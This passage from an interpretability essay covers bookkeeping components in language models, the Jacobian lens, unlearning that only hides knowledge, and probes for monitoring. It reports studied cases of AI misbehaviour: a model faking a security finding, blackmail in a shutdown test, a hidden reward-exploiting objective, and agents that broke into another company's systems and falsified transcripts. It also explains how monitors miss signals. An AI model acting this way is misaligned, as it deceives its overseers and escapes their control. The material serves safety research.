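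A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a class selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5, while a unit with the same average for every class has a selectivity of 0. "On the importance of single directions for generalization" reports that when units were ablated one at a time, their selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's accuracy would fall. The paper concludes that researchers who study only the easily interpretable units may miss much of what matters.

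In a follow-up the same year, Bolei Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity did not predict how much ablating it reduced overall accuracy. However, ablating a single unit could seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted this loss well. Both results can hold because, in a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The loss on particular classes is the more relevant measure for monitoring, where the concern is often one rare behaviour.

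Ablation can only show what a trained network depends on, and the network might have learned to work differently if its units had been less selective. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective that either discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging it improved one network's accuracy on small photographs by more than 2%. In another network, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network they tested less accurate.

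These experiments show that a network can perform well with few units tuned to the classes it has to recognise, but not that the remaining units lack a description. A unit that detects vertical edges would respond to nearly every class and have a selectivity close to 0, yet it is easy to describe. The index only measures tuning to the labels that researchers used, so a low score often has the same explanation as the apparent lack of tuning in the context-sensitive auditory neurons. The networks were also small image classifiers. Later work on language models, such as that of Tigges and colleagues, looked for whatever each neuron responds to instead of testing a fixed set of classes, and found a main function for most neurons.

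### What could count as noise in a language model

The argument about noise removal doesn't carry over directly from brains to language models. Running a trained network twice on the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no trial-to-trial noise to subtract. Chance normally enters when the model picks its next token, which then becomes part of the text that researchers can record and run again.

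Interference between features could play the part of shared noise. Suppose a model has one direction for deception and another for fiction, and the two overlap so that a monitor's reading along the deception direction is

reading = deception + 0.6 × fiction

Across many texts, the fiction term makes the reading vary for reasons unrelated to deception. Suppose a neuron tracks only the strength of the fiction feature, and fiction is equally common in test texts with and without deception. The neuron's average activation is then the same in both groups, so it is untuned to deception. But subtracting 0.6 times its activation from the reading leaves only the deception term.

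A probe trained on all the activations can learn this subtraction without anyone knowing what the neuron does. If a developer first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed between honest and deceptive texts, they would discard this neuron, and the probe would have more trouble distinguishing a lie from a story about a liar.

However, this neuron is tuned, because it responds to fiction. Any neuron in a language model whose activation varies must also be tuned to something. Its activation is a fixed function of the text, so if it changes from one text to another, it depends on some property of the text, even if nobody has a name for that property. An untuned neuron would have the same activation every time, so it couldn't reveal interference that varies. The shared noise in a language model comes from other content in the text, whereas in a brain it may come from changes in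 alertness that are unrelated to the stimulus.

This weakens the bookkeeping explanation for language models. A neuron that helps remove interference from a deception signal is doing bookkeeping for deception, but the interfering feature might be something a monitor should also report. Researchers would need to know what that feature is before calling the neuron harmless, and knowing it would give them a description of the neuron.

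Spike timing has no exact counterpart either, since a neuron in a language model produces only one number per word-piece. Averaging can still hide information in a similar way. If two replies are equally long, and a neuron has an activation of 10 on the third word-piece of one, 10 on the thirtieth word-piece of the other, and 0 everywhere else, its average activation is the same for both. A monitor that kept only the average would lose any information in the position. The previous section's neurons that respond to combinations can also carry content despite having flat averages.

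A neuron may appear untuned because no test included the variable it responds to, and this is the explanation that applies most easily to language models. A model can receive an enormous range of texts, so a neuron that looks inactive or constant on every text tested may still respond strongly to another. Detecting a rare trigger would require this kind of response.

Language models do have a major practical advantage, because researchers can record every unit and alter any of them. The mouse networks contained between 73 and 347 neurons, and the groups in Insanally and colleagues' study had two to eight, so most of the cells that influenced a recorded neuron were not recorded. In a language model, a researcher can record hundreds of thousands of neurons while the model processes a text, change one, and run the same text again, whereas no animal experiment can repeat a trial with everything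 else held fixed.

Such experiments could help distinguish the explanations. Suppose a later layer calculates the tuned neuron's activity minus 0.8 times the untuned neuron's, as in the two-neuron example. Replacing the untuned neuron's activity with its average would raise the typical error from 0.6 to 1, without favouring any particular answer. Replacing it with its value from an unrelated text would raise the error to about 1.3, because the layer would subtract unrelated noise, which adds to the noise already there. If the neuron only set a scale, either replacement would do almost no harm.

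A neuron that encodes information of its own should produce a different pattern. If the averages had missed this information, ablating the neuron would impair some decisions more than others, and a suitable probe could read those decisions from its activations. If the neuron responded to a variable that the test texts did not contain, replacing its activation with the average would have no effect until someone tested a text that contained that variable.

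## Components that turned out to do bookkeeping

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on several components of language models that had large effects but no apparent meaning. Most turned out to do bookkeeping, at least partly, and the best evidence usually came from replacing an activation with its average.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Most numbers in a language model's residual stream are small, with a median magnitude of about 0.2 in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to four of the roughly 40,000 numbers for a short sentence are far larger, with the biggest above 2,000. These "massive activations" always occupy the same two places in a word-piece's list of numbers, and only at the first word-piece and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost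 constant until layer 30.

Setting the massive activations to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But when Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages from 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model's performance depends on these activations being large, but not on how they vary from text to text.

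Attention heads seem to use the constant. Each head spreads a fixed total of attention over the word-pieces so far, even when none of them is relevant. From layer 3 onwards, most of that attention goes to the word-pieces with massive activations, which add nearly the same thing to the head's output every time. Researchers call these word-pieces attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines sinks as word-pieces that receive a very high share of attention and carry little information.

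Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a huge number makes a word-piece uninformative. Each block first normalises its input by dividing the list by its Euclidean length, apart from a fixed factor. Suppose two word-pieces have the lists (2000, 1000, 1, −1) and (2000, 1000, −3, 2). Both lengths are about 2,236, so both lists become roughly (0.894, 0.447, 0, 0), and the differences between them almost disappear.

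In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 word-pieces in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first in a text, so it hardly matters which one does. The first word-piece can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same calculation to it in every text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with altered designs. Adding a second normalisation step to each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without making the model worse at predicting text. Another change removed the sinks with little harm to the model. These results are easier to explain if the activations and sinks held no content, though a model could in principle move content elsewhere when its design changes. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes part of the account of how massive activations arise, reporting that one of the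 account's assumptions holds for only a few models, but it doesn't dispute that the activations act as constants.

A replication across many models changed the picture in one respect. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next word-pieces a model is choosing between. Their results on Wikipedia text include these:

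| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero | Fixed at their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Massive activations are essential in some models and have almost no effect in others, but they behave as constants in all of these models. The result is more convincing because the averages came from one collection of texts and the tests used others.

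However, *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that form later in a text and depend on what the text says. In the model Phi-3 Medium, word-pieces that attended to the same sink became similar, and the grouping persisted in deeper layers. These sinks seem to label the word-pieces that attend to them, so monitoring shouldn't exclude them just because first-position sinks are harmless.

### One weight among billions

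A single weight can matter as much as the massive activations. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.11% to 35.14%. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead left it at 69.22%.

A weight is the same on every input, so it can't hold information about a particular text. It can still pass that information on, because it multiplies one neuron's activation and adds the result to one dimension of the residual stream. The weight that Yu and colleagues removed is in an early MLP and helps create a massive activation, which shrank by 75% without it.

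They then removed the weight but restored the massive activation by hand. Accuracy rose only to about 50%, recovering just over 40% of what was lost. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy reached 12.79%, compared with 73.51% originally. This constant activation therefore explains less than half of the weight's importance. The weight also acts on every other word-piece, where it might supply more constants or pass on content. Fixing the neuron's contribution at its average for each kind of position would help show which.

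Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the locations Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights of the same type did nothing. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the evidence for this is weak because Yu and colleagues find critical weights by looking for activation spikes, not by their size. More usefully, Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the small model OLMo-1B and found nine weights that produced the largest spikes in every passage.

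### Neurons that set confidence

Some neurons in a model's last layer have large output weights but hardly favour any next word over another. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what they do. They write to the residual stream in directions that are almost ignored by the final step, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next word-piece. But the model normalises the stream before that step, so when these neurons increase its overall magnitude, normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

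Suppose the final list is (3, 1, n), the first two numbers give the scores for two possible words, and the model ignores the third. It divides the list by its length and multiplies by 5. The probability of the first word is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = 5 × (3 − 1) / √(3² + 1² + n²)

If n is 0, the gap is 3.16 and the first word's probability is 96%. If a neuron raises n to 9, the gap falls to 1.05 and the probability to 74%, so the first word is still the more likely one.

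To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average value, first letting the normalisation scale respond and then holding it at its original value. Holding the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six confidence neurons in GPT-2 small, it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. In LLaMA2-7B, fixing such neurons at their average changed the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction.

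Unlike massive activations, these neurons respond to the text. When a passage repeats itself, a model can become very sure of what comes next, and one neuron in GPT-2 small limits that confidence. Keeping the neuron's activation at or below its average from before the repeat cut the model's uncertainty by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the error when the model is confidently wrong.

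Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing the normalisation, retraining GPT-2 models to divide by a fixed number instead of each list's own spread. In the medium-sized model, fixing the top three confidence neurons at their average then had no effect. The effect also shrank in a control model that had the extra training but kept its normalisation, so the training explains part of the change. The altered model was overconfident, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval).

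Some evidence suggests that these neurons do more than set confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether they help regulate how readily a model copies from its prompt, because the attention heads that do the copying also drive them. If they do, they are harder to classify as bookkeeping, since copying affects which answer the model gives.

### Features that are active much of the time

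SAEs are meant to use each feature rarely, but some features fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features typically fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, so calling them "always active" is an exaggeration.

Dense features come from signals in the language model, not from a fault in SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE still learned dense ones.

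Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The pairing does come from the SAE, whose feature activations can't be negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that such an SAE should represent a frequently varying quantity with two opposite features. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative activations.

Several kinds of dense feature have routine functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others, near the end of the model, make next words that begin with a particular letter more likely. One pair closely follows the model's uncertainty. Ablating this pair made the model more confident, but the effect mostly disappeared when Sun, Stolfo and colleagues froze the normalisation scale, as it had for the confidence neurons.

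But some dense features carry meaning that changes from text to text. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for its buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along 11 such pairs and asked another language model which side of the pair each continuation matched. This judge couldn't identify the side in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These features may keep track of the current topic. A monitor that discarded every dense feature as bookkeeping would lose that information, and one that gave each feature a fixed label would misreport it.

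Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### Fixing a component at its average

These cases suggest a test for bookkeeping. Researchers replace a component's activation with its average and check, on many varied texts, whether the model's output changes. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the component for information specific to any of those texts. A second test, setting the activation to zero, shows whether the model needs the component at all, as it did for the neurons in Yavuz's capital-cities task.

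If replacing a component's output with its average changes only the model's confidence, the component probably regulates confidence. If it changes the answer on some texts, the component may carry content or remove interference from another signal. Some untuned neurons in the brain similarly remove noise.

The average has to come from comparable positions. Suppose a massive activation is 2,557 at the first word-piece of a 4,096-piece text and about zero elsewhere. Its average over all positions is about 0.6, so replacing the activation with that average would be almost the same as setting it to zero, and a constant would be mistaken for content. Owen and colleagues avoided this by averaging the first position separately from later ones.

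Some recent cases rest on weaker evidence. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports one unusually large number in every position of the model LLaDA-8B. Removing it makes the model repeat itself endlessly, and the paper likens it to a learned constant. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that a very small number of experts are pivotal. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Qwen models, these experts had their largest output at the same position in all 232 inputs checked. Bookkeeping is a plausible explanation for both findings, but a number can always be large, or always peak in the same place, and still vary in a way that matters. Showing that the model still works when these values are replaced with their averages would be stronger evidence.

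### What the test misses

A component that behaves as a constant on every text tested may vary on others. As with a neuron's rare modes, finding no exceptions in 1,000 random texts can't rule out exceptions in about 0.3% of texts. An attacker can also choose inputs unlike those tested.

Baroni and colleagues' largest model, GPT-2 XL, had a loss of 2.40 with fixed normalisation on a filtered set of texts, compared with 2.37 for the original model. Without the filter, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median hardly changed. A tiny number of sequences caused the whole increase. The filter had removed texts with word-pieces that were missing from the retraining data, such as control characters. Anyone who tested only on the filtered texts would have concluded that fixed normalisation was safe.

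The test can also miss components that matter only together. In the earlier example of three components that feed one unit, each would pass if tested alone because the other two can still make the unit fire. Testing every pair is impractical, since a model with 459,000 neurons has about 105 billion pairs.

A check that takes less work is to hold all the supposed bookkeeping components constant at once. If the output stays the same, the rest of the model can produce it without the variation in those components. Researchers should also test each component separately, because one may add a signal that another subtracts. Holding both constant would then leave the output unchanged, even though holding only one constant would change it.

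### Bookkeeping can still affect safety

A component that carries no content can still matter for safety, because one that sets confidence or scale affects every output. In the example with two words, suppose a system asks a human for help whenever the model's probability for its answer is below 80%. With the neuron active, the probability is 74% and the system asks. If someone disables the neuron, the probability rises to 96% and the system proceeds without asking, although the model has no better reason for its answer.

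Scale can affect a monitor too. In the same example, raising n from 0 to 9 triples the list's magnitude, so each of the other numbers is a third as large after normalisation. A probe that reads normalised activations with a fixed threshold could then miss a signal it would otherwise catch, even if the component responsible represents nothing dangerous.

This is a good reason to keep track of bookkeeping components, but not to search them for dangerous topics. Monitoring a massive activation for deception would be useless because the activation is nearly the same in honest and deceptive texts.

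### Watching for content and checking for change

Monitoring a component for content means using its activation on each text to infer something about that text. This requires a label or a trained probe, and it makes sense only if the activation varies between texts. Integrity checking determines whether a component still behaves as it did when researchers last tested it. This requires a reliable record of normal behaviour, but not knowledge of what the component means.

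A developer can check a weight exactly by comparing the stored number with the original. A constant activation varies slightly, so it has to be checked against a range. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, so a value of −900 would be a clear sign that something had changed. Comparing weights alone wouldn't be enough, because an unusual input can disturb a constant activation while every weight stays the same. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, 113 word-pieces don't produce a massive activation when they come first in the input.

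The activations of confidence neurons vary too much to monitor with a simple range. A developer could instead give the model a standard set of questions and check whether its answers are right about as often as its confidence implies.

Ordinary retraining complicates these checks because it legitimately changes many weights. But Yu and colleagues found critical weights in the same places after models had learned to follow instructions, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models kept largely the same confidence neurons after such training. The models' confidence had still changed, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference. Checking only the neurons would have missed that change, so a developer should also measure confidence directly.

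Integrity checking can only detect changes from the original model. If a component had a harmful function from the start, the reference record would include it as normal.

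## Whether harmful computation can sit in undescribed components

The case for hidden computation requires a probe and an ablation to implicate the same undescribed component. Most available experiments supply only part of this evidence, and how strongly they support the case depends on which part.

### Decoding information and using it

Researchers can decode information from a component if a probe trained on the component's activations for some texts can read that information from its activations for other texts. This shows that the component contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information.

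To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and leave everything else alone. If they replace a signal for "Spanish" with one for "French", and the model then treats the text as French, it was using that signal.

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers could read the word "Spanish" from its activations about equally often in four kinds of task. After the swap, the model identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Seven other passages gave similar results.

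The signal was therefore equally decodable in all four tasks, but the model used it in only two. The model must also have represented the language in some other form, or it couldn't have continued in Spanish. A failed swap shows only that the model didn't need the copy the researchers changed.

### Memorised documents in the SAE error

Some of the best evidence that an SAE's error contains sensitive information comes from privacy research. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether SAEs preserve the signs that a particular document was used in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to new material. Someone could use these signs to find out, for example, whether a company had trained its model on confidential records.

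The study split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, then trained separate detectors on the two parts. In Pythia models, detection was weaker on the reconstruction, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Differences in vector size, text length and vocabulary did not explain this, and a test with shuffled labels made chance an unlikely explanation.

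This fits the idea that SAEs mostly leave out rare features, since traces of a single document would be very rare. But the detectors show only that the information can be decoded. A model could carry traces of its training data that don't affect what it writes, and having seen a document is not a harmful behaviour. The result is more relevant in practice to developers who suppress unwanted behaviour by editing SAE features. Their edits don't change the SAE's reconstruction error, so they can't assume that information removed from the features is also gone from the activation.

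### What the J-lens reads

*Verbalizable Representations* divides activations differently, by what the model could put into words. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, scores every word-piece in the vocabulary by how much an activation tends to make the model produce it, immediately or later in the text. Shone and Dunlap used this lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream.

To build the lens for a layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream would change the numbers in the final layer, at the same word-piece and at later ones. This table of rates of change is called a Jacobian. It differs from text to text, so they average it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a single table, J. For an activation h, the scores are then

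scores = W × normalise(J × h)

where W is the model's own table for turning its final list of numbers into a score for each word-piece. The readout is the list of words with the highest scores.

Suppose an activation is (10, 1). On average, raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "secret" by 0.01, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0.4. If we ignore the normalisation, the score for "secret" is 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.5, and most of it comes from the smaller number. Now suppose that raising the second number by 1 instead raises the score by 0.8 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.8 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the J-lens gives it no weight, even though it affects the score in every context. The J-lens can therefore miss a signal whose effect depends on another variable.

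Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, starts from a comparison with the brain, where people can describe and deliberately use only some of the activity. In the middle layers of Claude, about 25 of the lens's word directions are typically active at once. Together they make up the J-space part of the activation, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

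Variance is a poor measure of importance, as the two-number example shows, so we can't conclude from it that 90% of the model's thinking is hidden. Some of what lies outside the J-space can also be described. The researchers found that most SAE features there deal with low-level syntax and bookkeeping, which people can often name.

The researchers also tested which part of an activation affects the model's answer. They used 90 questions that require an unstated middle step, such as working out that a clue refers to China before answering a question about that country. For each middle step, they found a direction without using the J-lens and split it into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the J-space part with that of a different middle step, such as another country, changed the answer to match in 61% of cases. Replacing the remainder did so in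 only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. So nearly four fifths of the remainder's effect depended on its influence over the J-space.

Most of a concept's variance may be outside the readable part, but the concept's influence on a two-step answer mostly passes through that part. This is moderately reassuring for anyone who wants to monitor a model's reasoning. However, the test used factual questions, whose middle steps usually have short, familiar names, and a step in a harmful plan might not have one.

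A preliminary report posted on a forum is less reassuring. Pranav Viswanath split the directions for concepts such as "elephant" and "secrecy" in Llama-3.3-70B into a J-space part and a remainder, and added each separately to the model's activations. The model could often name the concept when given the J-space part, but answered that it noticed nothing when given the remainder. The remainder still made the concept's word far more likely on neutral text, by a factor of up to about a billion from a tiny starting probability. A natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences, identified the concept almost every time.

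The result depends heavily on how many directions count as J-space. It appeared with 2,000, a cut-off Viswanath chose after trying several. With 200, the model named the concept from the supposedly unreportable part about half the time and never from the J-space part. The experiment also used artificial signals, and Viswanath describes testing natural activations as the next step. The experiment suggests that activity outside the J-space can influence a model's output, but not that models plan anything there.

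### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is training that is supposed to delete particular knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers usually check whether it worked by asking the model about that subject. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some unlearned models chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

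The methods hid knowledge in two main ways. Some created something like a switch, which disrupted the model's calculations whenever it read about cybersecurity. Others let the model work out the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers, largely by making a group of always-active neurons 3 to 50 times stronger, or more. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers the top choice again. Training had produced an easier solution than deletion, and the models weren't pretending to be ignorant.

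Other research supports the general finding. 凤凰网 reports that in 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models regained 88% of their former accuracy on other facts, which could not be inferred from the training facts. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models which looked successful at forgetting on standard tests did less well when researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even simple fine-tuning can accidentally bring back erased concepts, and looks for an explanation in models' internal representations.

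Editing named features doesn't solve the problem either. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) objects that SAE-based unlearning methods assume sensitive knowledge is confined to directions they can identify. Editing those directions may keep the knowledge out of the model's answers but leave it in the activations, as the memorisation study would suggest.

All this is strong evidence against judging a model only by its answers. It is weaker evidence that harmful computation sits in undescribed components, because Shone and Dunlap found what the questions had missed by looking inside the models. They could identify many of the neurons responsible and explain what those neurons did. Stored knowledge is also different from a plan, since a model can retain facts about cyberattacks without doing anything with them until somebody asks.

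### Components that wait for a rare input

A component that responds only to a rare trigger looks inactive until a test text contains that trigger. Ablating it on other texts changes nothing, so even a list of undescribed components omits it. Descriptions can miss a neuron's rare behaviors for the same reason.

*Verbalizable Representations* gives an example of how narrow the relevant conditions can be. It describes a model that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks in earlier work. The cheating had spread to other misbehaviour, and later safety training had corrected the model's behaviour in chat but not in longer coding work. When the model started to answer an ordinary coding request, its J-lens readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". This signal was absent on requests unrelated to code, so an auditor who tested only everyday conversation would have found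 nothing wrong with either the answers or the readouts.

A different model in the same paper showed the opposite pattern. It had been trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and they never appeared in a version without the hidden objective. So a trained-in objective can leave signs in almost any context, including those where it doesn't affect the answer. We can't infer from two purpose-built models which pattern is more common.

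The rare-input argument is hard to answer because there will always be an untested input. But it applies equally to well-described and undescribed components, so it's mainly a reason to test on more varied texts and to look for methods that don't require knowing which input triggers a behaviour. In one such method, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Their method starts from the weights, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, but like integrity checking, it needs a trustworthy original.

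### Misbehaviour that named directions revealed

Several behaviours that matter for safety depend on directions that people can name. In the simplest case, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Before that, one might reasonably have expected refusal to be spread over thousands of neurons with no obvious meaning.

A more worrying example concerns models that recognise when someone is testing them. In one scenario in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. While the model was still reading, its J-lens readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

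The researchers then ablated the directions for 28 word-pieces related to testing, such as "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7%). Ablating so many directions may have had other effects, but the model's written reasoning changed in the expected way, and it began to treat the shutdown as real. In most runs it still refused to blackmail anyone, on ethical grounds. Without the internal readout, the original score of zero would have seemed stronger evidence of good character than it was.

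Named directions can also reveal misbehaviour as it happens. In one internal coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a security flaw and decided to insert a false one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed course. "Fake" appeared as it wrote the verb "add", before its text showed any sign of deception.

The J-lens can also detect a change of persona. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played another character, or had drifted from its usual one over a long conversation, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but they didn't when it answered as itself. In the model that cheated on coding tasks, deception-related words were most common when the researchers made its reply begin with "I". The researchers cautiously suggest that the misbehaviour may have become part of how the model represents itself.

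These cases count against the idea that harmful computation naturally ends up in parts that nobody can read. We can't infer from them how often it does, because they include only what the tool managed to detect. Models with planted misbehaviour are better for estimating misses, since researchers know what they ought to find. The J-lens found signs of the misbehaviour in both planted cases here. But the logit lens, an older tool that skips the averaged Jacobian, found neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model with the hidden objective. Someone using only the logit lens might have concluded that the objective was in an undescribed part of the network, even though the J-lens could find signs of it.

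### Whether a plan has to leave traces

There is also a general argument that a plan can't be completely hidden. To influence what the model does later, a plan must reach later layers and tokens, which can receive information only from earlier activations or from text the model has already written. The plan must therefore be present in those activations or that text, in a form the model's weights can use, so a complete record of both would include it.

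Some experiments support a stronger claim, that the record is also readable. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" was already in the J-lens readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped its direction for that of "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the readout in that order through successive layers.

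Counting characters is a counterexample to the stronger version. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

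The model had been using the line length in a form that the J-lens couldn't read. That form was still in the activations, and earlier interpretability work had found representations of line length by other methods. The basic argument therefore holds, but it guarantees only that a trace exists, not that the trace has a name or that a particular monitor will detect it.

A harmful computation may be harder to read the more practised it is. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each word-piece, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. The model seems to need the J-space to combine information in new ways, but not for routine tasks. If the same is true of misbehaviour, a model that has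 to work out how to deceive someone in an unfamiliar situation should be easier to catch than one that has learned a harmful response as a habit.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. It cites practised behaviour and concepts that have no one-word name as reasons for doubt. Harmful behaviour can persist undetected by internal monitors.

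The issue matters more as models do more of their reasoning silently. Removing the J-space directions hurt performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results. Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. People monitoring such a model will see fewer of the steps in its text and will have to rely more on tools that read activations. But Claude also seems to need the J-space to solve new problems in several steps, so those steps may be among the easier ones to read.

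## Monitoring activity that nobody has described

A monitor can use parts of a network that nobody has described. The research on mixed selectivity found that researchers can decode a variable from a population of neurons without knowing what any one neuron does, and the same is true of a language model's activations. Monitors that read raw activations therefore have access to whatever a sparse autoencoder leaves out, although they may not make good use of it.

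Activations are also harder for a model to tamper with than its written record. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Reading transcripts is still very useful. OpenAI says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

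### Probes on raw activations

To build a probe, a developer collects texts in which a model shows a certain behavior and texts in which it doesn't, and records the model's activations on both. The simplest method subtracts the second group's average activation from the first group's to get a direction. To score a new activation, the monitor multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results.

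Suppose activations average (10.2, 0.9) when a model cheats and (10, 0.1) when it is honest. The direction is (0.2, 0.8), so

score = 0.2 × first number + 0.8 × second number

The activation (10, 1) scores 2.8 and (10, 0) scores 2.0. A threshold of 2.4 separates them, although the SAE in the earlier example gave them identical features. But an honest text with the activation (15, 0) scores 3.0 and causes a false alarm. A probe trained on individual examples could learn that the first number varies a lot for irrelevant reasons and give it less weight.

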